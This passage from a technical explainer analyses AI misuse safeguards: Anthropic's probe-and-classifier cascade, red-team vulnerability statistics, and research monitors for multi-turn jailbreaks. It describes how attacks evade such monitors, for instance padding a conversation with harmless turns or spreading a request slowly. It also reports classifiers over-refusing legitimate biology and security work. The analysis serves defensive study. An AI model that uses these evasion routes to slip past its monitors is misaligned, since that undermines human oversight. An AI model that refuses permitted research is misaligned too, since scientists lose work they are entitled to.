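A cascade can also lose attacks. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so

recall of the cascade = (share of attacks that stage 1 flags) × (share of those that stage 2 flags).

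If the first stage flagged 98% of attacks and the second flagged 95% of those, the cascade would catch about 93% overall. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

### Replacing the first stage with a linear probe

The first stage was now the most expensive part, so the researchers looked for something cheaper to put in its place. They chose a linear probe, which uses activations that Claude computes anyway. At token t, the probe joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one long list ψₜ and computes

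zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b.

W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. zₜ is a logit, which σ converts into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 means 50%, 4 means about 98%, and −4 means about 2%. The activations at each token depend on the text before it, so the probe's score can reflect the earlier conversation even though the probe doesn't process the text directly.

The probe adds very little computation. For a model with L layers and d activations per layer, it needs about 2Ld arithmetic operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, for which the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

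A probe that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, because one odd word can produce a high logit. The researchers therefore trained it on the average of the last M logits, a method they call sliding window mean (SWiM) smoothing:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁).

The probe averages logits over a window of M = 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −4, the average is −3.25, so the probe still rates the text as harmless. Harmful text should produce high logits over a longer stretch. In tests, both much shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through.

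In use, the probe replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight. The probe then needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

### Why a harmless opening should not count against the probe

The probe has to score every token, but each training exchange has only one label for the whole text, y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. Two exchanges can share the same harmless opening even though only one later turns harmful. If training applied each exchange's label to all its tokens, that opening would be labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, and the probe could do no better than rate it at 50%.

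A probe trained that way would assign high risk scores to the ordinary questions that begin many attacks. With a threshold low enough to catch real attacks, it might block people who ask the same questions for legitimate reasons.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each position its own weight in the loss:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

Both sums cover all positions from M to the end of the exchange. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log σ(z̄ₜ) for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − σ(z̄ₜ)) for a harmless one. The weights add up to 1 and are largest where the probe assigns the highest probability of harm. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those positions.

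In a harmful exchange with three positions, the averaged logits might be −4, −4 and 4. The probe has correctly rated the opening harmless and the ending harmful. With equal weights, the loss would be about 2.7, nearly all of it from the opening. The softmax instead puts 99.9% of the weight on the last position, which reduces the loss to about 0.02, so training hardly changes how the probe scores the opening.

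Suppose the probe gives the same three scores to a harmless exchange, so the last score is a false alarm. The loss would be about 1.4 with equal weights, but it is about 4.0 with the softmax weights. Training therefore penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which suits a system where one flag is enough to stop a reply.

The probe still has a high loss if it scores every position in a harmful exchange as harmless. The weights depend on how the scores compare within the exchange, so if every position has a logit of −4, all positions have equal weight and the loss is about 4.0. To reduce the loss, the probe must score at least part of the exchange as harmful.

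The softmax-weighted loss performed better than a version the researchers tried that trained only on the highest score in each exchange. Using only the highest score ignores every other position, which can make training difficult.

### Combining the probe and the classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with the external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. The classifiers had not been trained on any of these people's work. When the probe used all layers, its attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than that of the smaller classifier from the cascade and nearly as low as that of the Haiku classifier. It did worse with fewer layers. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. This is a disadvantage for chemistry and biology researchers, and an average over all traffic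 could hide it.

The probe and the Haiku classifier did better together than either did alone, and better than the two external classifiers combined. Their scores were also less correlated than those of the external classifiers, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which probably inflates the results a little, although equal weights worked almost as well.

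These tests used existing attacks, so attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe. The researchers acknowledge that the tests may also understate the attack success rate, because an attack counted as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

The production system combines the two. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier also scores the exchange. The final score is

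z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier).

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. A strongly negative classifier score can therefore override the probe's flag. But the classifier only receives exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't catch harmful ones that the probe misses.

On real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or roughly one in 110 of those the probe escalated.

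Google has studied a similar cascade for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the second stage is a general language model with written instructions, and the probe has two thresholds instead of one. The language model runs only when the probe's score falls between them, so a developer can save computation by moving the thresholds closer together. Anthropic's system, by contrast, sends every exchange the probe flags to the classifier, even those with the highest scores.

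### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The one they call "last generation" is their own implementation of the 2025 design, which has separate input and output classifiers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer at least six of eight test questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

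| System | Compute cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The costs cover only the safeguards, not the protected model. If the last generation added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the original system did, a system at 3.5% of that cost would add about 0.8%. This is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for the production system on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

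The production system uses little compute because the probe adds almost none and the Haiku classifier handles only 5.5% of traffic. Compared with running that classifier on all traffic, the production system uses about 5.5% as much compute and the earlier cascade 43%, which gives the eightfold reduction that the researchers report.

### Two refusal rates for the older design

The older design has two reported refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%. The 0.38% rate is for the original 2025 system. The 0.073% rate is for the last-generation system in the table, which has the same basic design but uses different classifiers. The researchers set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured its refusal rate on production traffic at a different time.

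The size of the reduction in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic says that the production system reduced refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the researchers' own version of the older design, the reduction is about 32%. The production system refuses more often than either intermediate version, with a rate about 39% higher than the two-stage cascade's, so its improvement over that cascade is mainly that it uses less compute.

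Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless queries flagged could be lower. The figure comes from a shadow deployment between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the results.

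### What the red teams found

Participants made about 198,000 attempts to attack the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Participants found four such attacks on the last-generation system, which took an average of 27 hours to find, and one on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

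Anthropic concludes that no red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak for the new system. This is true if a universal jailbreak must get the model to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues also define the term as a strategy that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and the one high-risk vulnerability meets that definition.

The program's participants also found no attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A paid program's failure to find such an attack therefore does not rule out that someone with more skill or better tools could find one. The UK's and the US's government AI testing institutes and the research organization FAR.AI tested various versions, but the paper does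 not say who found these jailbreaks or whether the same experts attacked the production system.

### How much of the difference could be chance

The vulnerability rates are based on very small counts (13, 2, 5 and 1). A simple check is to assume that vulnerabilities are found independently and at a constant rate per query, so each count follows a Poisson distribution. If two systems had the same underlying rate, the vulnerabilities would tend to divide between them in proportion to the number of queries each received.

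Let n be the total number of vulnerabilities in both systems, and q the newer system's share of the queries. The probability that the newer system has k or fewer of them is

P = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries to the first two systems, or 24.5%. With equal rates, it should have had about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities. It had 2, and the probability of 2 or fewer is about 25%.

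The same calculation for the other systems gives these results. The 95% intervals show which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with each count:

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | 95% interval for the rate per thousand | Probability of so few if the rate equaled the last generation's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 | |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 25% |
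| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 11% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 15% |

Taken individually, none of the three newer systems is clearly better than the last generation. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they shared the last generation's rate, the probability of 8 or fewer would be about 4.5%. This is some evidence that classifiers that read both sides of an exchange are more robust, though it depends on treating three different systems as one.

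There is almost no evidence that the production system is more robust than the two-stage cascade. If both had the same vulnerability rate, a split of 1 against 5, or one even more favorable to the production system, would occur about half the time. Even finding no vulnerabilities in a campaign of this size would have been only modest evidence of an improvement over the last generation, since that would happen about 4% of the time if the rate had not changed.

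Real attacks are also less independent than the calculation assumes. Someone who finds one weakness can often find variations of it, and thousands of queries may come from a single unsuccessful idea. Both effects make the results depend more on luck, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues gave participants sample questions and grading criteria, replaced four of the eight target questions, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. They also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The samples should have made attacks easier to find, while the lower payments may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes. The protected model also varied among Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, although the researchers consider the classifier more important than the model it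 protects.

Discovery times don't show which system is hardest to break. The researchers point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours, but this minimum comes from a single attack. The quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

### What the system covers

The researchers trained and tested these classifiers on content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so the phishing case would be outside their scope even if all three requests arrived in one conversation. The published results also don't separate long conversations from single prompts, so they don't show how much of the protection extends to multi-turn jailbreaks. Because the classifiers judge one conversation at a time, they cannot connect the parts of a task split across several accounts.

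Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the protections for its more dangerous models, also limits its case to CBRN capabilities. This narrow scope makes it easier to keep the overall refusal rate low, because most users never ask about these topics.

Some cases within that range remain difficult. Salon's *Anthropic says it blocked use of bad actors developing bioweapons* (2026) describes how Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic acknowledged that the research could have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and the proposed site was a military research institute. A classifier that reads the whole exchange still has to classify such a request without information about what the applicants would do with the results.

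### Use in newer models

In its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic says that it still uses classifiers and that false positives remain a problem. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, the company is temporarily using a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false positives. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

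In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it expects the model's cyber classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. Less capable models also have lighter protection in biology. According to Anthropic's summary of its tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological safeguards as Opus 5.

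The two-stage design has also spread beyond CBRN. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Opus 5's cyber safeguards use a probe to screen all traffic and a trained language model to check the conversations the probe flags. The production system's red-team results on weapons questions do not necessarily apply to these safeguards. Requests for legitimate security work often look much like requests for help with an attack, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for a nerve agent.

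Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 can now pass a flagged request to a less capable Opus model instead of refusing it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions triggers this switch. Because the user still gets an answer, each false positive does less harm, and Anthropic can set a stricter threshold. Most of the remaining harm falls on scientists who need the stronger model.

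In October 2026 Anthropic described another layer, which judges the conversation after each reply. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation included a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the assessment requires little extra computation.

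On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be high for a system that blocks replies, but is more acceptable for one that selects conversations for review. The method covers Anthropic's usage policy broadly, so it could flag a phishing campaign, which the CBRN classifiers do not cover. However, its recall figures measure agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both miss does not lower them.

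## Running risk scores that carry over from turn to turn

A classifier that reads the dialogue history processes much of the same text again at every turn. A monitor can instead rate only the new turn and keep a running score for the session. If rₜ is the risk of turn t and Sₜ₋₁ is the score so far, the new score is

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, rₜ).

The monitor flags the conversation when Sₜ reaches a threshold θ. The function f, called the update rule, determines how much earlier turns count.

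### Four ways to combine turn scores

With the score starting at 0, four simple update rules are:

- the mean, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Sₜ₋₁)/t;
- the maximum, Sₜ = max(Sₜ₋₁, rₜ);
- the plain sum, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ;
- the decayed sum, Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + rₜ, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old score at every turn.

Their final scores for three conversations, with λ = 0.5, are:

| Turn risks | Mean | Maximum | Plain sum | Decayed sum |
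|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.56 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.1, forty times | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

The mean and the plain sum do not distinguish the first two conversations. The maximum and the decayed sum are higher for the second, which ends with a risky turn. If its four turns were reversed, the decayed sum would be about 0.23 instead of 0.98, and the other three results would not change.

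An attacker can easily lower the mean by adding harmless turns. Ten opening turns with a risk of 0 would lower the second conversation's mean from 0.3 to about 0.09. This padding does not lower the maximum, but the maximum does not reflect a gradual build-up of small risks. Flagging a conversation by its maximum is also equivalent to the any-turn rule, so false alarms become more likely as the conversation grows.

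### Long conversations and slow attacks

The forty turns rated 0.1 might come from a programmer whose questions about killing processes sound slightly alarming. With a threshold of 1, the plain sum flags this conversation at turn 10. It would eventually flag almost any harmless conversation, because turns are rarely rated exactly 0.

If every turn has the same risk r, a decayed sum levels off at r/(1 − λ), which is 0.2 for r = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor flags neither the programmer nor an attacker who spreads a request over forty turns that each rate 0.1.

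Slower decay lets the score climb higher. With λ = 0.9, it approaches 1 and passes 0.7 at turn 12. The monitor now catches the slow attack, but it also flags the programmer at the same turn. No update rule can separate these two conversations, because their turn ratings are identical.

In the phishing case, each of the three requests might get a rating close to 0, so their total would stay low. A monitor therefore needs better inputs as well as a good update rule. The published systems differ mainly in the information they add to the turn ratings.

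### A decayed sum with added warning signs

Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, propose a system of that name (TCA), which updates its score by

Rₜ = αRₜ₋₁ + βIₜ + γPₜ.

Iₜ is a risk rating from a language model that checks the user's request and the reply together for shifts in intent. Pₜ adds a fixed weight for each of four warning signs: a change of language, a change of subject, time sensitivity and prohibited content. TCA allows the exchange if the score is below the lower threshold, warns the user if it is between the lower and upper thresholds, and blocks the exchange if it reaches the upper threshold.

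The worked example for TCA comes from MHJ, the collection of human-written attacks that Sheta and colleagues also used. A user begins a story about legal loopholes and exploitation in which people call robots "immigrants". This exchange has a rating of 4 and warning signs worth 0.6, for a score of 2.12, which is above the warning threshold of 1.65 but below the blocking threshold of 2.475. The story then moves on to trafficking and evading the police. The rating rises to 5, the warning signs stay at 0.6, and TCA blocks the exchange with a score of 3.256.

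If the three weights add up to 1 and the score starts at 0, these figures imply α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. The second exchange alone then contributes 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.62, which is above the blocking threshold. TCA would have blocked it even without the score carried over from the first exchange, so the example does not show that the running score helps.

With these weights, a turn's contribution to the TCA score also fades quickly, with only 0.3³, or 2.7%, remaining after three more turns. If every exchange had a rating of 3 and no warning signs, the score would approach 0.5 × 3 / 0.7, or about 2.14. TCA would warn the user from the second turn onward but would never block.

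Kulkarni and Namer tested TCA on 156 MHJ entries that obscure their purpose, and say it performed consistently on the other tactics in the collection. But they report neither an overall detection rate nor a false-positive rate on harmless conversations. They warn that TCA depends heavily on its settings, and that errors of just 10% to 15% in the weights or thresholds can impair it.

### Rereading the history at every turn

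*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines three judgments from prompted language models, without training a model. The first is a rating of the current message's risk from 1 to 5. The second is whether the whole conversation shows malicious intent. The third is whether the model's reply could help someone cause harm later, even if the reply breaks no rule. THRD makes this third judgment only under certain conditions, such as when the message is medium-risk or the conversation is at a late stage.

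With Rₜ as the rating of the current message, the score is

Fₜ = Rₜ + (1 − (Rₜ − 1)/4) · Ωₜ₋₁, where Ωₜ₋₁ = √(αH² + βE²).

H and E are the previous turn's judgments of the history and the reply, each set to a constant γ if unfavorable and 0 otherwise. THRD adds a penalty δ when the score has not fallen over the last three turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers under safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

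The factor in front of Ω gives the history less weight when the current message is riskier. A rating of 4 or 5 exceeds 3.5 by itself, so THRD refuses the message whatever came before. Without the penalty δ, THRD refuses a message rated 3 only if Ω exceeds 1, a message rated 2 only if Ω exceeds 2, and a message rated 1 only if Ω exceeds 2.5. History therefore affects refusals only for messages that look harmless or ambiguous, which are the ones multi-turn attacks rely on.

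Unlike TCA's score, Fₜ does not include a scaled-down copy of the previous score. THRD gets most of its information about earlier turns from the transcript, which the history reader processes again at every turn. On a single RTX 4090 graphics card, the complete analysis added about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with the other.

Once the score has exceeded 3.5, THRD also refuses all later messages in the session without evaluating them, so one false alarm ends the conversation for a legitimate user. Ma and colleagues accept this for applications where security matters most, but suggest that general-purpose systems may need a way to recover.

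They compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two defenses designed for single prompts, which they applied to each turn separately. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench goals, in percent:

| Model and attack | Undefended | PROACT | SAGE | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, X-Teaming | 100 | 63.5 | 86.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, X-Teaming | 86.7 | 47.4 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tempest | 84.3 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
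| Llama 3 8B, Tempest | 84.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.6 |

THRD did much better than judging each turn separately when tested against the multi-agent attack X-Teaming, but only slightly better against Tempest, which searches many possible conversations at once.

An ablation on Llama 3 with X-Teaming also suggests that the history matters. The turn rating alone reduced attack success from 86.7% to 33.3%, and the full system reduced it to 1.6%. Removing the history reader from the full system raised the rate to 26.1%, and removing the reply check raised it to 17.1%. Allowing the system to reconsider after a refusal raised the rate only to 5.2%.

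The evidence for the exact formula is much weaker. Ma and colleagues tried six alternatives, including a plain weighted sum and a maximum in place of the square root, and attack success stayed below 2% with all of them. Shuffling the earlier turns before the history reader received them also made little difference, raising attack success from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. But these experiments used the Tempest attack, which defenses without memory also stop, so they could hardly have shown an effect of memory.

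The tests for side effects did not involve memory either. THRD raised false refusals on XSTest by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%, but XSTest consists of single prompts, so it did not test the history term, the trend penalty or the permanent refusal. Under the published formula, three equal scores in a row trigger the trend penalty even when they are low, so a long, uneventful conversation would incur it repeatedly. Ma and colleagues also seem to have chosen the thresholds and the wording of the turn-rating prompt using the same kinds of tests they report, which makes the results less independent than results on held-out data.

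The attacks were short, with at most seven turns for X-Teaming, and when THRD detected one, it nearly always did so within three turns. Ma and colleagues expect detection to be harder when attackers spread their intent over much longer conversations.

### Adding up signals or blocking on any one

Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, object to combining several judgments into one number because averaging can dilute a single clear sign of an attack. Their system asks a separate language model four questions: what the request would accomplish, whether the user claims authority to unlock an answer, whether the conversation is escalating, and whether the reply is harmful. One unfavorable answer blocks the turn. This is similar to taking the maximum risk score across turns, but it is applied across different kinds of evidence.

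They compared it with their own versions of THRD and TCA on two sets of 50 attacks each. One contains ActorAttack conversations, which split a goal into innocent-looking questions, and the other contains human-written attacks from MHJ. The first two columns give attack success rates, and all figures are percentages:

| Defense | ActorAttack | Human-written attacks | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
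| None | 30 | 74 | 0 |
| THRD-style | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| TCA-style | 24 | 50 | 14 |
| Cognitive Firewall | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Cognitive Firewall without its reply check | 16 | 32 | 2 |

The comparison is not a fair test of the original systems, because Guida and colleagues set the constants by hand and left out THRD's reply check. They describe the results as a lower bound on what those designs can do. They had also developed their own prompts on conversations from the same attack sets, although attack success was still only 4% and 14% on held-out conversations.

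The last row of the table suggests that most of the gap may come from the Cognitive Firewall reading the reply before the user receives it, rather than from avoiding an average. Without its reply check, the Cognitive Firewall let through 16% and 32% of the attacks, much closer to the THRD-style system's 20% and 40%. THRD's original reply check would not have fully closed the gap, because it evaluates a reply after the user has received it and only raises the score for the next turn.

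### Counting what the conversation has disclosed

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (July 2026), by Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, adds up something more specific than risk. Their Conversational Risk Accumulation framework computes three signals after every turn:

- D, drift, compares the current state of the conversation with the user's original purpose. It is (1 − cos φ)/2, where φ is the angle between numerical representations of the two texts.
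- A, accumulated disclosure, measures how much the model has revealed about each person, organization or place, and counts sensitive details more heavily.
- G, the compliance trend, measures whether refusals have become rarer over the last six turns. It is above 0.5 if they have, and 0.5 if there is no trend.

The default score is

CRA = 0.35D + 0.45A + 0.20G,

and the system issues a warning at 0.45.

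Accumulated disclosure (A), like a plain sum, does not fall unless the developer adds decay. It grows faster as a profile nears completion. For example, if the system tracks six equally sensitive details about one person, revealing three gives A = 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, and revealing all six gives A = 1.

The other two signals keep the score from depending on disclosure alone, but they cannot easily trigger a warning by themselves. If the conversation has moved to an unrelated subject, cos φ is near 0 and D is about 0.5, which adds 0.175 to the score. A flat compliance trend adds 0.1. Together they add 0.275, so A would have to reach about 0.39 to trigger a warning.

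Mishra and colleagues tested the framework on generated eight-turn conversations. The attacks fall into three types: fragmentation, which splits up a prohibited request; conditioning, which wears down the model's refusals; and aggregation, which collects details about a person. Each attack has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject. The researchers set each threshold on validation conversations to catch 90% of attacks, then scored 240 held-out conversations.

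The fixed weights worked poorly overall, with an AUC of 0.598 (0.5 is chance) and 66.7% of harmless conversations wrongly flagged. The AUC was 0.985 for the fragmentation type and 1.000 for conditioning, but aggregation brought the overall result down with an AUC of 0.159. The harmless conversations in the aggregation type were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, so they contained more recognizable names than the attacks, which were about invented people. The system counted disclosures without distinguishing a biography of a public figure from a dossier on a private person.

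The compliance trend also depends on a crude measure based on a list of words typical of refusals. On 200 held-out turns, this measure agreed with Llama Guard 3's labels only 11.5% of the time, which was no better than chance after statistical correction.

### Learning the update rule

Mishra and colleagues also trained a small network, CRA-Net, to replace the fixed weights. At each turn it receives the three signals and five simpler measurements, including the length of the reply and the number of new names. It stores a list of 128 numbers, hₜ, instead of a single score. CRA-Net is a gated recurrent unit, a standard type of network whose update rule is

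hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ.

Here h̃ₜ is a candidate for the new state, zₜ contains values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The network uses the current turn and its stored state to compute a separate decay rate for each entry, whereas a decayed sum uses the same rate at every turn. Another small calculation turns hₜ into a probability that the conversation is unsafe.

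Training discourages CRA-Net from using conversation length as a shortcut. A second network is trained to predict the length from CRA-Net's stored state, and CRA-Net is penalized when the prediction is accurate. A variant called CRA-Net DA is penalized similarly if the type of attack can be predicted from its stored state.

Because the benchmark reused a limited set of sentences, Mishra and colleagues repeated the experiment on a paraphrased version. They then tested the trained networks on 750 attacks from CoSafe, a collection of human and red-team conversations, and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user messages. The AUC in each test was:

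| Detector | Original benchmark | Paraphrased benchmark | CoSafe attacks and real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | not reported | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | not reported | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The two guard models read the full transcript without training on this benchmark. Their paraphrased results are for a larger version with five attack types. Their near-perfect scores suggest that the text contains all the necessary evidence and that CRA-Net loses some of it by reducing each turn to eight numbers. However, CRA-Net has only about 52,000 parameters and gives a score at every turn.

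The fall from 0.993 to 0.829 indicates that CRA-Net's first result depended partly on the wording of the generated conversations. Its 0.919 on the CoSafe attacks is encouraging, but this score measures how well it ranks conversations, not how well it classifies them at a fixed threshold. With the threshold from the generated data, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats. False alarms in the framework's other tests also varied widely with the threshold. Since the attacks and the harmless chats come from different collections, the network may have partly learned to recognize the source. Three turns also leave little time for risk to accumulate.

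CRA-Net did worst on attack types missing from its training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on two of the original three types and tested it on the third, the AUC was 1.000 for conditioning, 0.447 for fragmentation and 0.000 for aggregation. A value of 0.000 means every harmless conversation scored higher than every attack. With four training types and paraphrased text, the average AUC on the missing type rose to 0.628, but the AUC for fragmentation was 0.339. Fragmentation is the type closest to a decomposition attack, so a provider could not count on CRA-Net to recognize a new way of splitting up a task.

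### A safe region instead of a running total

Other researchers treat the conversation as a state that changes with each turn, and try to keep it inside a safe region. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks* takes this approach from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as robots and aircraft. It uses a neural barrier function to detect and filter harmful content. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its purpose as preventing unsafe transitions.

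In control theory, a barrier function h assigns a number to each state x. States with h(x) ≥ 0 are safe, and the boundary lies at 0. A common condition for moving from one state to the next is

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − κ) h(xₜ), with 0 < κ ≤ 1.

If h(xₜ) is 0.8 and κ is 0.5, the next state must have a value of at least 0.4, and the state after that must have at least half of whatever value the next state reached. As long as every step meets this condition, the system can approach the boundary but cannot cross it. A controller enforces the condition by rejecting or changing any action that would violate it. In a dialogue, the equivalent would be filtering the user's message before the model answers.

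Unlike a running total, which keeps rising in a long conversation, a barrier function depends only on the current state, however many turns led to it. A programmer could therefore stay well inside the safe region for forty turns. A slow attack would eventually come close to the boundary, provided the state retains enough of the early turns to represent the attack's progress.

Engineers can often derive a robot's equations of motion and specify which positions are dangerous, but for a dialogue, a network has to learn both the state and the boundary between safe and dangerous states from examples. The mathematical guarantee then applies to the learned function, which may place an unfamiliar attack well inside the safe region. As with CRA-Net, the protection depends on how well the training conversations represent future attacks.

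### Gradient signals across turns

A provider with access to the model's internals can also compute turn ratings from gradients or activations. Sheta and colleagues' adaptation of GradSafe, which the section on separate classifiers introduced, is a running score of this type. At each turn it applies the gradient test g to the latest W user messages and keeps the highest result:

Sₜ = max(Sₜ₋₁, g(uₜ₋W₊₁, …, uₜ)).

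With W = 1, it rates each message separately. Larger windows weakened detection on Llama 3.1 8B, even in long conversations. When harmless text dilutes the signal inside a window, taking the maximum over turns cannot restore it.

Even with W = 1, the test did no better than chance against successful Crescendo attacks. Sheta and colleagues explain that the attacker's messages produce gradients like those of ordinary messages until the model writes the unsafe reply, which the detector does not check. No update rule can recover evidence that is missing from every turn rating. Crescendo was not designed to evade this detector, so attackers can succeed without knowing about the gradient test.

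Another result supports this explanation. The AUC of 0.50 excluded 51 attack runs that had failed for technical reasons and contained only the original harmful request, stated openly. Including them raised the AUC to 0.59. The detector responded to direct requests but did not recognize the same kinds of goals when Crescendo approached them gradually.

### Activation signals across turns

In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (September 2026), Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart using a model's activations as the attack progressed. This seems to be the opposite of what Sheta and colleagues found in their study from the same month. Husieva and Alvarez studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under the Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming attacks.

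Their method computes a direction in the space of possible activations,

v = (average activation for harmful cases) − (average activation for harmless cases),

and rates a new case by how far its activations lie along v. They computed one such direction from single prompts, one from single prompts placed after harmless filler turns, and one from the final turns of complete attack conversations.

The direction derived from complete conversations generally separated harmful from harmless cases best, and the full history gave the strongest signal. Removing the earlier turns or joining them into one message usually weakened it, so the model's internal representation of harm seems to depend on the accumulated conversation as well as the latest message. Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that part of the improvement may simply come from later messages stating the harmful purpose more openly.

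The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Sheta and colleagues compared gradients from user messages with a fixed reference based on single harmful prompts. Husieva and Alvarez gave the model the whole conversation and fitted a new direction to conversations. A model may therefore represent the harm clearly in a direction that a detector fitted to single prompts does not measure.

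A detector can perform much worse if it uses the wrong direction in the model's representation. Suppose harmful and harmless conversations differ by three standard deviations along the best direction, and the random variation is normally distributed and equal in all directions. A detector using the best direction has an AUC of about 0.98. With the same representation, a detector whose direction has a cosine of only 0.3 with the best one measures a difference of 0.9 standard deviations and has an AUC of about 0.74.

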